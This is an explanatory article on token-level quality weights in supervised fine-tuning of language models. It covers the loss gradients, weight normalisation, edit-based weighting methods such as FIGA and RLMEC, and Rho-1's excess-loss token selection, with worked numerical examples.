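# Token-level quality weights in supervised fine-tuning of language models

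## What does fine-tuning teach, and what does a token weight change?

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, called the prefix, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program then picks one token, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again. Researchers who use terms from reinforcement learning call the model a policy, meaning a rule that assigns these probabilities for any prefix. The model gains most of its abilities from pretraining on a very large collection of text.

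Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually follows pretraining. Developers collect prompts with example answers, known as demonstrations, and adjust the model's parameters to make the tokens of those answers more probable. This teaches a general text predictor to follow instructions or to lay out a solution step by step. Ordinary SFT counts every token of an answer equally. A token weight is a number that multiplies one token's part of the training loss, so that training can reinforce good tokens, ignore unimportant ones and discourage bad ones. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers about twenty token-level methods for reasoning models alone, all from 2025 or 2026.

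### The ordinary loss and a wrong word

Suppose a demonstration contains the false sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney." and that each word and the full stop is one token. At each position, training feeds the model the demonstration's text up to that point and computes the probability the model gives to the next token in the demonstration, called the demonstrated token. At the sixth word, the prefix is "The capital of Australia is", regardless of what the model would have written itself. At the full stop, the prefix also includes "Sydney". This procedure is called teacher forcing.

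During SFT, the model predicts each token from a prefix taken from the demonstration, but in use it continues from its own output. The position paper *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting mismatch, called exposure bias. A small error changes the context for everything after it, and SFT gives the model no practice in recovering. The paper suggests giving extra weight to tokens that correct an earlier slip. This can help only where the training text contains such tokens. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that the contexts remain teacher-forced under weighting, meaning that the prefixes still come from the demonstrations.

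The loss at each position is the cross-entropy, which here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the demonstrated token. Write *x* for the prompt, *y_t* for the token at position *t* of the answer, *y_{<t}* for the tokens before it and π for the model's next-token probabilities. The ordinary loss for one answer is then

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The same quantity is also called negative log-likelihood. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* that it rests on the assumption that the right distribution over next tokens puts probability 1 on the demonstrated token and 0 on every other. That is a strong assumption even for good data, since most sentences could continue in several acceptable ways. For the faulty sentence, the target distribution gives "Canberra" a probability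 of 0.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "capital", 0.8 to "Australia", 0.05 to "Sydney" and 0.95 to the full stop. We leave the other words out of the count.

| Demonstrated token | Probability *p* | Loss, −log *p* | Push on its logit, 1 − *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Australia | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Sydney | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| full stop | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
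| Total | | 3.38 | 1.30 |

The one wrong token supplies about 89% of the loss. The last column needs a short derivation.

### The gradient on the logits

Before a model outputs probabilities it computes a raw score for each token, the logit *z*. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad -\log \pi_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

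Now differentiate with respect to the logit of some token *k*. The first term contributes −1 if *k* is the demonstrated token *y* and nothing otherwise. The second contributes π_k. Together,

$$\frac{\partial(-\log \pi_y)}{\partial z_k} = \pi_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y],$$

or, for all tokens at once, π − e_y, where e_y is the vector with a 1 at the demonstrated token and 0 elsewhere. Training moves against the gradient. It therefore pushes the demonstrated token's logit up by 1 − *p* and pushes every rival's logit down by that rival's own probability, and the two sides balance exactly. "Sydney" gets an upward push of 0.95 out of a total of 1.30 on the four demonstrated logits, or 73%. The matching 0.95 of downward push falls mostly on whatever the model had preferred. If the model knew the right answer, "Canberra" takes the worst of it.

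Sydney's part of the push is smaller than its part of the loss because the logarithm grows without limit as *p* falls, while the push can never exceed 1. This matters for reading the literature. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) recasts SFT as reinforcement learning with an implicit reward of 1/*p* for the demonstrated token, and blames that factor for excessively large gradients. For "Sydney" the factor is 20. But it appears only when one rewrites the gradient as an average over tokens drawn from the model itself, and the model draws "Sydney" only one time in twenty, so on average the two cancel. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025), which uses the same rewriting, adds the caveat that the gradient on the logits stays bounded. The sound part of the complaint is more modest: SFT pushes hardest where the model disagrees most with the demonstration.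 (The 73% is also a statement about logits. All positions share the same parameters, and how far a push on a logit moves those parameters differs from one context to another.)

### Positive, zero and negative weights

The weighted loss puts one number in front of each term:

$$L_w = -\sum_t w_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

and the gradient on the logits at position *t* becomes *w_t*(π − e_y). Setting every weight to 1 gives back ordinary SFT. If the weight itself depends on the model's probabilities, the usual practice is to apply a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat the weight as a constant during the update; without it, differentiating the weight would add a further term. Yu and colleagues write a more general form with a second multiplier for the whole example, which leaves the balance between the tokens of one answer as it was.

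Supervised fine-tuning already routinely gives some tokens zero weight. Thinking Machines' documentation page *Cross-Entropy* describes weights of 0 or 1 that select which of the assistant's turns in a conversation to train on. The other text stays in the prefix as context but contributes no loss. Quality weighting applies the same method to tokens within an answer.

If "Sydney" gets weight 0, the example's loss drops from 3.38 to 0.38 and the summed push from 1.30 to 0.35, with "Australia" now accounting for more than half of each. Training on the sentence no longer directly teaches the model that Sydney is the capital, but it doesn't teach it that Canberra is, either. A model that already preferred "Sydney" would roughly keep that preference, though training on the other tokens could shift it through the shared parameters. The model still learns to predict the full stop with "Sydney" in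 the prefix, because a zero weight removes the token's term from the loss but leaves the text unchanged.

A positive weight changes only the size of the push. With a weight of 0.5, the push towards "Sydney" is 0.475 instead of 0.95; with a weight of 2, it is 1.9. If the weight stays fixed and no other example pulls the opposite way, even a small positive weight moves the probability of "Sydney" towards 1, as ordinary SFT does, but more slowly. Li and colleagues state formally that a non-negative weight can strengthen, weaken or cancel the push towards the demonstrated token but cannot reverse it. They note that this applies to only one component of the loss, since other tokens' updates may still move the same probability in either direction. They also warn against assuming that doubling a weight doubles what the model learns, because the weight alters the whole course of training instead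 of scaling a finished result.

A negative weight reverses the push, so training penalises the demonstrated token. At a weight of −1, the logit of "Sydney" goes down by 0.95 and the logit of every other token goes up in proportion to that token's current probability. The largest increase therefore goes to whichever alternative the model already favours, whether that is "Canberra" or "Melbourne". The process also has no natural end, because a negative push grows as *p* falls towards 0 and the loss term goes to minus infinity, whereas a positive push fades as *p* nears 1.

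Shen and colleagues would reserve negative weights for problems such as hallucinations, toxic content and broken reasoning, zero for tokens of no use to the task, and weights well above 1 for rare and critical tokens. They argue on general grounds, without measuring it, that graded weights can in principle follow the true value of tokens more closely than a choice between 0 and 1, but that they also amplify noise in the signal, which makes the binary choice more robust. This seems plausible for the example, where an annotator can say with confidence that "Sydney" is wrong but would struggle to say whether "capital" deserves 0.6 or 0.8.

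### Dividing by tokens or by weights

Training code usually turns the sum into an average, and with weights it can divide by either the number of tokens or the sum of the weights. Ordinary SFT on the four tokens multiplies each token's gradient by 1/4. If "Sydney" has weight 0, dividing by the number of tokens keeps the multiplier for the other three at 1/4. Dividing by the sum of the weights, which is now 3, raises it to 1/3, so "capital", "Australia" and the full stop each contribute a third more to the total gradient than in ordinary SFT.

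In plain gradient descent, the size of a step is the learning rate times the gradient, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by it. *InfoSFT* (2026) uses this to drop a global scaling factor from its weights. If the weights average 0.1, dividing the weighted loss by the number of tokens cuts the step to a tenth, while dividing by the sum of the weights restores it. When experimenters compare a method that shrinks the step in this way with ordinary SFT at the same nominal learning rate, part of what they compare is the difference in effective learning rate.

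Most of this work uses Adam-family optimisers, which scale each step by the recent size of the gradients, so a constant gradient factor largely cancels but one that varies from batch to batch does not. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* acknowledges that, although its comparison holds the nominal learning rate and the outer normalisation fixed, the average weight in a batch can vary and shift the effective gradient scale.

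Software differs in what it divides the summed token losses by, and users sometimes don't notice. In the loss function of PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, the "mean" setting takes a weighted mean, and tokens marked as ignored are left out of both the average and the gradient. A reply to Philipp's forum thread, *Question about weight in CrossEntropyLoss*, confirms that the divisor is the sum of the weights in the batch. If the user instead multiplies a token's loss by zero and takes an ordinary mean, that token still counts in the divisor. Thinking Machines sums the terms without dividing, so a batch with more trained tokens produces a larger gradient. Dividing by the sum of the weights is dangerous when some weights are negative, because the sum can be close to zero or even negative, and a negative sum would reverse every token's effect on the model. Dividing by the number of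 tokens is safer in that case.

*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the scale of the weights matters in practice. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model for mathematics, was fine-tuned with several weighting rules, first with raw weights and then with weights rescaled to average 1 within each batch or each answer. The model then answered each test problem 16 times and was scored on its average accuracy and on the share of problems it solved at least once. One of the rules, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) from *On the Generalization of SFT*, weights each token by the model's own probability for it. DFT's average accuracy was 35.9% with raw weights, 35.8% with batch rescaling and 37.5% with rescaling per answer, against 23.5% for ordinary SFT, so its lead on this measure does not come from the scale of the weights. But on the share of problems solved at least once, DFT scored lower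 than ordinary SFT with raw weights (53.9% against 55.5%) and higher with batch rescaling (57.8%). Part of that difference may be chance, since the raw-weight DFT figure had a standard deviation of about one point over three random seeds. Still, a claimed gain of two or three points means little without knowing how the weights were normalised.

### Where the weights come from

The discussion so far assumes that the weights are given. In the example, a person who knows some geography can see that "Sydney" should get a weight of 0 or less, but training code needs some signal to set that weight.

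An external quality signal is evidence about a token from outside the model being trained, such as an annotator's mark, a teacher model's judgement, or a correction of the answer. FIGA, for instance, takes its weights from the differences between a poor answer and an improved version of it. A confidence weight comes from the probabilities of the model being trained, and DFT is the best-known case. Both can appear in the formula as *w_t*, but they carry different information.

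If we correct the demonstration to "The capital of Australia is Canberra", a model that has learned little about Australia may give "Canberra" a probability of 0.05 too. DFT would then give the true word the same weight as the false one, 0.05, whereas an annotator would give "Sydney" 0 and "Canberra" 1. Li and colleagues note that a low probability may mean that the model is uncertain and can learn from the demonstration, or that it assigns high probability to a sound alternative and the demonstration is flawed. The probability of the demonstrated token cannot distinguish these cases, and researchers disagree about whether to give low-probability tokens less weight or more. *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) presents both formulas. DFT weights each token by its probability, *p*. A baseline built on the focal loss, an older method for concentrating training on hard cases, uses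 (1 − *p*) raised to a power, which at power 1 gives "Sydney" a weight of 0.95.

Shen and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between "intrinsic" and "external" signals. Intrinsic signals come from inside the model. They need no annotation and scale easily, but they may reinforce a falsehood because the model is confident in it. External signals provide truth from outside the model, but they require curation and often apply only within one domain.

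Some methods are borderline cases. *PriFT* computes its weights from a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning. This keeps the weights from drifting during training, but the frozen copy provides no independent evidence about Australia, so for judging quality they are still confidence weights. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) sorts tokens into groups and balances the loss between them. The groups can come from a stronger language model that labels each token as answer, citation or prose, or from the frozen model's own predictions, without any labels. Even the stronger model's labels give only a token's role, not whether the token is right.

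### Methods that judge whole answers

The better-known methods of training on quality judge an answer as a whole. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) typically uses people's comparisons of answers to train a reward model, a model that learns to score answers as people would. It then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the classic algorithm for that second step, makes tokens more or less probable according to how much better or worse than expected the outcome was, and limits how far one update can go. In the version described in Together AI's *Loss Functions*, the limit takes effect once a token's probability has moved about 20% from its reference value. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It trains directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative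 to the rejected one, with a fixed reference model as the baseline.

PPO in this setting trains the model on answers it has just generated. This takes more computation than using SFT's fixed demonstrations, but it trains the model on the kind of prefix it will have to continue in use. DPO can use a fixed set of answer pairs. It compares whole answers, and its effect on each token follows from that comparison. If the preferred answer ends in "Canberra" and the rejected one in "Sydney", the shared opening words cancel out and only the tokens from the first difference onward affect the comparison. DPO lowers the probability of all of these tokens in the rejected answer, including the full stop after "Sydney", which is correct.

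## How can a poor answer and its correction be turned into token weights?

If the better of two answers is an edited copy of the worse, a program can align them, find which tokens the editor changed, and give each token its own weight. *Beyond Imitation* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023; presented at ICLR 2024) uses this comparison in a method called FIGA, which raises the probability of tokens the editor added, lowers the probability of tokens the editor removed, and ignores the rest.

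Other researchers were already training models on edits. *Second Thoughts are Best* (2022) uses pairs of texts, one at odds with human values and one in line with them. It trains a model to write out the chain of edits that turns the first into the second, then refines the model with reinforcement learning. FIGA instead uses edits to set the weights. SALT, a method closer to FIGA, appeared a month before it in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (2023). SALT aligns a model's summary with a person's edited version and combines ordinary likelihood training with "unlikelihood" training, which lowers probabilities.

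### From a poor answer to a small correction

FIGA builds its training data from the model's own poor answers. Guo and colleagues collected prompts and reference answers from five public datasets, some of human preferences between answers and others of general instructions. Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters, answered each prompt, and a public reward model scored its answer and the reference. The researchers kept a prompt only if Alpaca's answer scored below 1, the reference scored above 3 and the gap between them exceeded 3.5. An answer at 0.5 with a reference at 3.2 would pass the first two tests but fail the third, because the gap is 2.7.

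Next, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) compared the two answers and classified the main fault in Alpaca's as inaccuracy, missing detail, poor structure, or something else, such as harmful or irrelevant content. Guo and colleagues then used a prompt for that fault to instruct ChatGPT to repair Alpaca's answer with material from the reference while changing as little as possible. They wanted a target close to what Alpaca would write, because training directly on the references would also have pulled the model towards other writers' style and wording, a change they call distribution shift.

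This produced 17,333 sets of prompt, poor answer and revision, and ChatGPT's work cost an estimated $21.45. On average, the reward model scored Alpaca's answers at −1.07, the revisions at 1.78 and the references at 3.94. Turning Alpaca's answer into the revision took about 39 edits, while turning it into the reference took about 76. The revisions closed 57% of the gap in reward with about half the edits. They were still far from minimal in the everyday sense, since ChatGPT's output averaged 143 tokens per example and 39 edits is more than a quarter of that length.

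### From the correction to the weights

To find the changed tokens, FIGA uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of additions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Write ŷ for the original answer, ỹ for the revised one, and *d*(*i*, *j*) for the distance between the first *i* tokens of the original and the first *j* tokens of the revision. A program fills in a table of these distances from the start of both texts:

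$$d(i,j) = \min\big\{\, d(i-1,j)+1,\;\; d(i,j-1)+1,\;\; d(i-1,j-1)+\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i \neq \tilde y_j] \,\big\}.$$

The three options are to delete a token of the original, to add a token of the revision, or to pair one token from each, which adds no penalty if they match. Tracing the route with the lowest total penalty back through the table labels every token as unchanged, added, deleted or substituted.

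Two functions turn the labels into weights. In the revised answer, a token gets α if the editor added it or substituted it for another, and γ otherwise. In the original answer, a token gets β if the editor deleted or replaced it, and 0 otherwise:

$$\tilde r_t = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{added or substituted}\\ \gamma & \text{unchanged}\end{cases} \qquad\quad \hat r_t = \begin{cases}\beta & \text{deleted or substituted}\\ 0 & \text{unchanged.}\end{cases}$$

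The loss has one sum for each answer:

$$L_{\text{FIGA}} = -\sum_t \tilde r_t \log \pi(\tilde y_t \mid x, \tilde y_{<t}) \;+\; \sum_t \hat r_t \log \pi(\hat y_t \mid x, \hat y_{<t}).$$

In the general weighted loss, tokens of the revision have weight α or γ, and tokens of the original have weight −β or 0. The main experiments used α = 1, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.

Suppose the model wrote "The capital of Australia is Sydney." and the editor changed "Sydney" to "Canberra". "Canberra" gets weight 1 and "Sydney" gets −0.5. The other words and the full stop are the same in both versions, so they get 0.

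Since the model chose "Sydney" itself, it probably found the word likely. Take a probability of 0.7 for "Sydney", 0.1 for "Canberra" and 0.2 for all other tokens together. The loss is −log 0.1 + 0.5 log 0.7, or about 2.30 − 0.18 = 2.12. Both terms apply to the same prefix, so their pushes on the logits add up:

| Token | Push from training on "Canberra" | Push from penalising "Sydney" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
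| Canberra | +0.90 | +0.05 | +0.95 |
| Sydney | −0.70 | −0.15 | −0.85 |
| All others | −0.20 | +0.10 | −0.10 |

Most of the decrease in the probability of "Sydney" comes from the positive term, so the explicit penalty adds little here. The penalty matters more after the first change, because the two answers no longer share a prefix and training on the revision no longer directly lowers the probability of the original's wrong tokens.

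Guo and colleagues also penalized only removed tokens with a loss below 0.6, or a probability above about 0.55. With its probability of 0.05 in the earlier example, "Sydney" would not be penalized, and training would only push the model towards "Canberra".

### The analogy with PPO

Guo and colleagues describe FIGA as a simplified form of reinforcement learning. PPO multiplies each token's term by an advantage *A_t*, an estimate of how much better or worse than expected the token turned out. If one leaves out the limit on the size of an update and the penalty for straying from a reference model, as they do, the PPO loss is

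$$L_{\text{PPO}} = -\sum_t \frac{\pi(\hat y_t \mid x, \hat y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\hat y_t \mid x, \hat y_{<t})}\, A_t,$$

where π_old is the model that generated the answer. At the start of an update the two models agree, the ratio is 1, and the gradient is minus the sum of each *A_t* times the gradient of log π. FIGA's gradient has the same form, with α or −β in place of the advantage. It needs no second network to estimate advantages and no copy of the old model.

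FIGA resembles PPO less once training begins. PPO keeps generating and scoring answers from the current model, while FIGA's answers and weights stay fixed. If the model stops answering "Sydney" and starts answering "Melbourne", PPO can sample the new mistake and penalise it, but FIGA's data still contain only the "Sydney" mistake. The tokens FIGA encourages also come from ChatGPT instead of the model's own answers, so this part of the method is closer to imitation than to trial and error.

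### What the 2023 results rest on

Guo and colleagues tested the trained models on seven measures: the reward model's score on held-out prompts, general knowledge (MMLU), resistance to common falsehoods (TruthfulQA), two tests of social bias (CrowS-Pairs and WinoGender), and ChatGPT's ratings of free-form answers to two sets of prompts (Vicuna and WizardLM). Averaged across all seven, FIGA scored 34.9, PPO 33.1, DPO 32.7 and ordinary SFT 31.1. PPO used 84,908 training examples, nearly five times as many as FIGA.

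The comparison also included two methods that learn from ranked answers. Chain of Hindsight (CoH) labels answers as helpful or unhelpful in the training text, and RRHF adds a ranking loss to fine-tuning on the best answer. The published averages are 32.7 for CoH and 31.3 for RRHF, but recomputing them from the individual scores gives 31.3 and 32.7, so the two figures appear to be swapped. The other averages are correct to within rounding.

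| Method | TruthfulQA | Average of all seven, recomputed | Average without TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before further training | 33.7 | 31.7 | 31.4 |
| SFT | 22.0 | 31.1 | 32.6 |
| CoH | 28.2 | 31.3 | 31.8 |
| RRHF | 32.9 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| DPO | 34.8 | 32.7 | 32.3 |
| PPO, same prompts | 30.1 | 31.5 | 31.7 |
| PPO, 85,000 examples | 36.7 | 33.1 | 32.6 |
| FIGA | 42.0 | 34.9 | 33.7 |

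FIGA's lead over SFT totals 26.9 points across the seven measures, and 20 of those points come from TruthfulQA. More than half of that 20-point gap is due to SFT lowering Alpaca's TruthfulQA score from 33.7 to 22.0, while FIGA raised it to 42.0. On the other six measures, SFT improves on Alpaca by 1.2 points on average, and FIGA improves on SFT by another 1.1. That lead is small enough that it could easily depend on the run, and Guo and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs.

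TruthfulQA, as used here, is a multiple-choice test. The model gets a question right if it assigns the correct option a higher probability than any other, so a 20-point lead needn't mean that its written answers are much more truthful. The evidence on written answers is weaker. FIGA and SFT tied at 8.3 out of 10 on the WizardLM prompts, and FIGA led by 8.6 to 8.4 on the Vicuna prompts. The average combines these ten-point ratings with percentages, so they hardly affect it. Three human judges preferred FIGA's answer to SFT's on 17 of 30 prompts (57%), which is well within the range of chance. They preferred FIGA's answer to DPO's more clearly, on 73%.

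These results are for a 7-billion-parameter model from early 2023, with GPT-3.5 as its editor. They show that edit-based weights can work in one setting, but they are weak evidence of how large the gain would be for a current model.

### The data and the loss

FIGA changes both the training text and the weights, so its lead could come from either. Guo and colleagues removed parts of the data pipeline one at a time. Without reward filtering, the average score fell from 34.9 to 32.1. When they left out ChatGPT's revisions and had FIGA compare Alpaca's answers directly with the references, it fell to 31.1.

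That last figure equals the average for ordinary SFT, so edit-based weights brought no overall gain when the better answer was written independently of the worse one, even though the reward model rated the references more than two points above the revisions. This is probably because the edits between two independent answers mostly record differences in style and phrasing, which FIGA treats as differences in quality. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* reports a similar difficulty. When reference summaries were treated as edits of the model's own summaries, alignment marked 45.59% of the tokens as changed. Post-processing reduced this to 19.07% to keep training stable, but it also removed 21.38% of the data.

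Isolating the effect of FIGA's loss requires a comparison with ordinary SFT on ChatGPT's revisions, which is FIGA with α = γ = 1 and β = 0. It is unclear whether the published SFT baseline was trained on the revisions, because Guo and colleagues describe it only as training on "pairs of data" and elsewhere define SFT as the special case that uses the references. If it used the references, no experiment shows how well the revisions work with equal token weights. They have released the reference, Alpaca's answer and the revision for every prompt, so the missing experiment would be easy to run.

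The closest experiment raised γ from 0 to 0.3, which gave unchanged tokens some positive weight. The average benchmark score fell from 34.9 to 33.0. This is evidence for ignoring unchanged tokens, but TruthfulQA accounts for three quarters of the drop, and MMLU rose slightly, from 40.8 to 41.2. A weight of 0.3 can also give unchanged text a large share of the total. If about 39 tokens of a 143-token answer have weight 1 and the other 104 have weight 0.3, the unchanged tokens hold nearly half of the positive weight.

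Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint*, tested minimally edited solutions without token weights. They fine-tuned models on question answering and mathematics, using the model's own correct solutions plus either reference solutions or minimally edited versions of its wrong ones. The edited versions did better by 0.4 points on question answering at both model sizes, and on mathematics by 1.4 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.03 for the 13-billion-parameter model. These gaps are small compared with the 3.8 points that FIGA lost without revisions. The tasks differ, but the contrast fits the view that small edits matter mainly because FIGA's weights depend on them.

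The amount and kind of data also mattered. FIGA averaged 31.8 with 4,000 examples, hardly above Alpaca without FIGA training, and 33.4 with 8,000. When Guo and colleagues trained on two sets of 3,971 examples each, preference data gave 30.5 and instruction data 32.8, so the method does not depend on prompts like those the reward model was trained on.

### Other ways to pick the good tokens

Edit distance is one of several ways to choose which tokens in a revision to encourage. Guo and colleagues tried three others, all without the penalty on removed tokens, so their results should be compared with FIGA without that penalty, which averaged 34.2.

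| Which tokens of the revision get a positive weight | Average |
|---|---|
| Tokens that edit distance marks as added or substituted | 34.2 |
| Tokens that occur nowhere in the original answer | 32.7 |
| Words that ChatGPT credits with any improvement | 31.6 |
| All words, with ChatGPT's scores setting the weights | 31.4 |

The second rule ignores position, so if the editor inserts "not" into a false sentence and the original answer contains "not" elsewhere, the inserted "not" gets weight 0 even though it corrects the sentence. For the last two rules, ChatGPT scored words from 0 to 5 for how much they improved the answer. The graded version rescaled these scores to between 0.7 and 1.3 and gave 0.3 to every word ChatGPT did not score. This put weight back on background text, a choice that had lowered FIGA's own score.

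Edit distance worked better than having a language model score each word. The language model had already done the harder part by choosing what to change, and edit distance only recovers those choices. Scoring every word is a different task, which GPT-3.5 may have done badly. TruthfulQA again inflates the differences. On the other six measures together, edit distance led the three alternatives by between 0.5 and 1.0 points.

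### What edit distance misses

An edit-distance program checks only whether two tokens are identical. This works well if the editor replaces only "Sydney". If the editor instead writes "Canberra is Australia's capital.", the shortest route from the original takes five edits, counting "'s" as a token, and keeps only "Australia" and the full stop. FIGA then encourages "Canberra", "is", "'s" and "capital" in the revision. In the original, it marks "The", "capital", "of", "is" and "Sydney" for a penalty, although only "Sydney" is wrong. The words "is" and "capital" appear on both lists.

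Reordering causes the same problem, since Levenshtein distance has no operation for moving text. It counts a moved sentence as a deletion in one place and an addition in another, and may penalise true statements because they came too late in the answer. FIGA's pipeline can cause such reordering because, when ChatGPT judged that structure was the main fault, the pipeline then prompted it to rephrase the answer using the reference's structure. The requirement to keep edits few reduces the problem but cannot eliminate it.

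All changes also count alike. If "Sydney" becomes "Canberra, not Sydney", the comma gets the same weight as "Canberra".

Some methods based on DPO try to replace exact matching with a measure of meaning. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Li, Huzhang and colleagues, 2025) matches tokens between a preferred and a rejected answer by semantic similarity and gives more weight to the pairs that carry meaning. It finds the matches with optimal transport, a mathematical method for pairing two distributions with the smallest total mismatch. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) prompts the model to judge which of two answers is better and derives the weights from its attention, which requires two extra passes through the model per example. Both papers report better instruction-following than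 earlier preference methods, and neither method needs the two answers to be near copies. But attention only indicates which tokens the model focused on while judging, and a model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is Australia's capital may focus on the right tokens and still misjudge the answers.

Weights based on edits can be misplaced when the visible error follows from an earlier one. Take the answer "Australia's largest city is its capital, so the capital is Sydney." The smallest edit that makes the conclusion true changes "Sydney" to "Canberra" and leaves the false premise in place. Training on this edit with FIGA's weights would encourage "Canberra" after an argument for Sydney and penalise "Sydney", even though it follows from the premise. In a mathematical solution, an error in the second line can alter every later number. A corrector then has to change them all, and edit distance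 gives each change the same weight as the correction of the original error.

### Finding the first wrong step

Chen and colleagues tackled this problem with a method called RLMEC. They asked Claude 2, a larger model, to find the first wrong step in a solution and then rewrite the solution with minimal edits. They used the results to train a second model to do both jobs. This rewriting model reads the question, the reference solution and the attempted solution, and gives each token of the attempt a probability *P_t*. A token that it would replace gets a low probability. The reward for the token is

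$$R_t = \text{clip}(P_t - 0.5,\; a,\; b),$$

where clipping moves any value outside the range from *a* to *b* to the nearest end. The range is −0.1 to 0 for wrong solutions and 0 to 0.5 for right ones. In a wrong solution, a sound token with *P_t* = 0.98 gets a reward of 0, and a bad one with *P_t* = 0.02 gets −0.1. One of their examples is a number series in which the model correctly reasons that each number is six times the previous one, and then picks the wrong option. The low reward falls on the option letter and leaves the reasoning alone.

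RLMEC uses these rewards in a version of PPO, so it trains on solutions sampled from the model. It also fine-tunes the model on the rewritten solution through an imitation term, which uses Levenshtein distance to give changed tokens more weight than unchanged ones. This term resembles the positive half of FIGA with γ above 0. For the 13-billion-parameter model, RLMEC averaged 68.6% on question answering and 44.3% on mathematics, compared with 64.9% and 42.2% for SFT.

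RLMEC depended mainly on its imitation term. Removing that term cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 58.2% to 7.4%. Removing the token-level supervision instead changed accuracy by less than a percentage point on each of four tests, and slightly raised it on GSM8K. The case for token-level rewards in RLMEC is therefore weaker than its headline results suggest. The experiments also do not show how much the edit weights contributed within the imitation term.

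FIGA did poorly as a baseline in this study. On question answering, it scored 54.9% with the 7-billion-parameter model, against 58.8% for SFT, and 55.2% with the larger model, against 64.9%. It also scored below the models it started from. Two of FIGA's developers, Wayne Xin Zhao and Ji-Rong Wen, also worked on RLMEC, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the result. Unlike the tasks in the original study, these required short chains of reasoning ending in a multiple-choice answer. Chen and colleagues don't analyse the failure or give mathematics results for FIGA. The gap of more than nine points at the larger size is a strong reason not to assume that FIGA's advantage carries over to other data.

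### Corrections from the current model's mistakes

Recent work still uses small corrections but relies less on comparing two finished texts. In *InT* (2026), the model being trained compares its own failed reasoning with a human-written solution, identifies the step where it went wrong and proposes a replacement for that step. The method relies on the fact that finding a mistake with the solution at hand is easier than solving the problem. In its examples, the model continues from the corrected step and reaches the right answer. FIGA has no such check on whether a changed token matters to what follows.

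Edits can also come from ordinary use, since people constantly correct what writing assistants and coding agents produce. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) analyse how to learn from these corrections. One can treat the edited text as a demonstration, as the preferred half of a pair, or as a sign of how much work the original left for its user. Their theoretical results show that the best choice depends on the user, the data and the model. Combining the three approaches outperformed each one alone in two test domains.

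The closest recent successor to FIGA is *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026), which teaches models to follow instructions about how to reason. The model generates a response, and an editor proposes a replacement at the point where the response breaks the instruction. The corrected span starts at the first token that differs. If the model would return to its original text after the span, the span grows one token at a time until the model continues differently. The model then writes the rest itself, which avoids aligning two finished answers and mistaking a paraphrase for an improvement.

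The average corrected span is shorter than two tokens, and the cross-entropy loss applies only to these spans. On the text between edits, a separate term penalises the model for moving its next-token probabilities away from those of the base model. FIGA with γ = 0 has no such term, so its probabilities on unchanged text can shift. The method also addresses the limit in FIGA's analogy with PPO. After a first round on a fixed set of edits, it collects new failures from the current model and corrects them. If the model had replaced "Sydney" with "Melbourne", training would then include a correction of the new mistake, provided that the editor detected it.

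## What else can say which tokens are good?

Most fine-tuning data contain one answer per prompt and no corrected version to compare it with. For such data, researchers have judged tokens using a second model, an unmodified copy of the model being trained, the final answer, each token's role in the text, and human annotations.

### Comparing two models' losses

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, first measured how unevenly a model learns different tokens. They continued pretraining TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on web pages about mathematics and tracked the loss on individual tokens. The loss fell markedly on only 26% of tokens. It stayed low on 51%, stayed high on 11%, and rose on 12%.

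To find the tokens worth training on, they first trained a reference model on a smaller, carefully chosen body of text. They then scored each token by its excess loss, meaning the loss of the model in training minus the loss of the reference model:

$$L_\Delta(y_t) = -\log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}) + \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

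The highest-scoring tokens in a batch get weight 1 and the others 0. Lin and colleagues kept 60% of tokens for TinyLlama and 70% for Mistral-7B. The method requires training the reference model and running it once over the whole corpus.

Suppose that the reference model has read good geography.

| Demonstrated token | Probability, model in training | Probability, reference model | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
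| Canberra | 0.05 | 0.80 | 2.77 |
| Sydney | 0.05 | 0.01 | −1.61 |
| full stop | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

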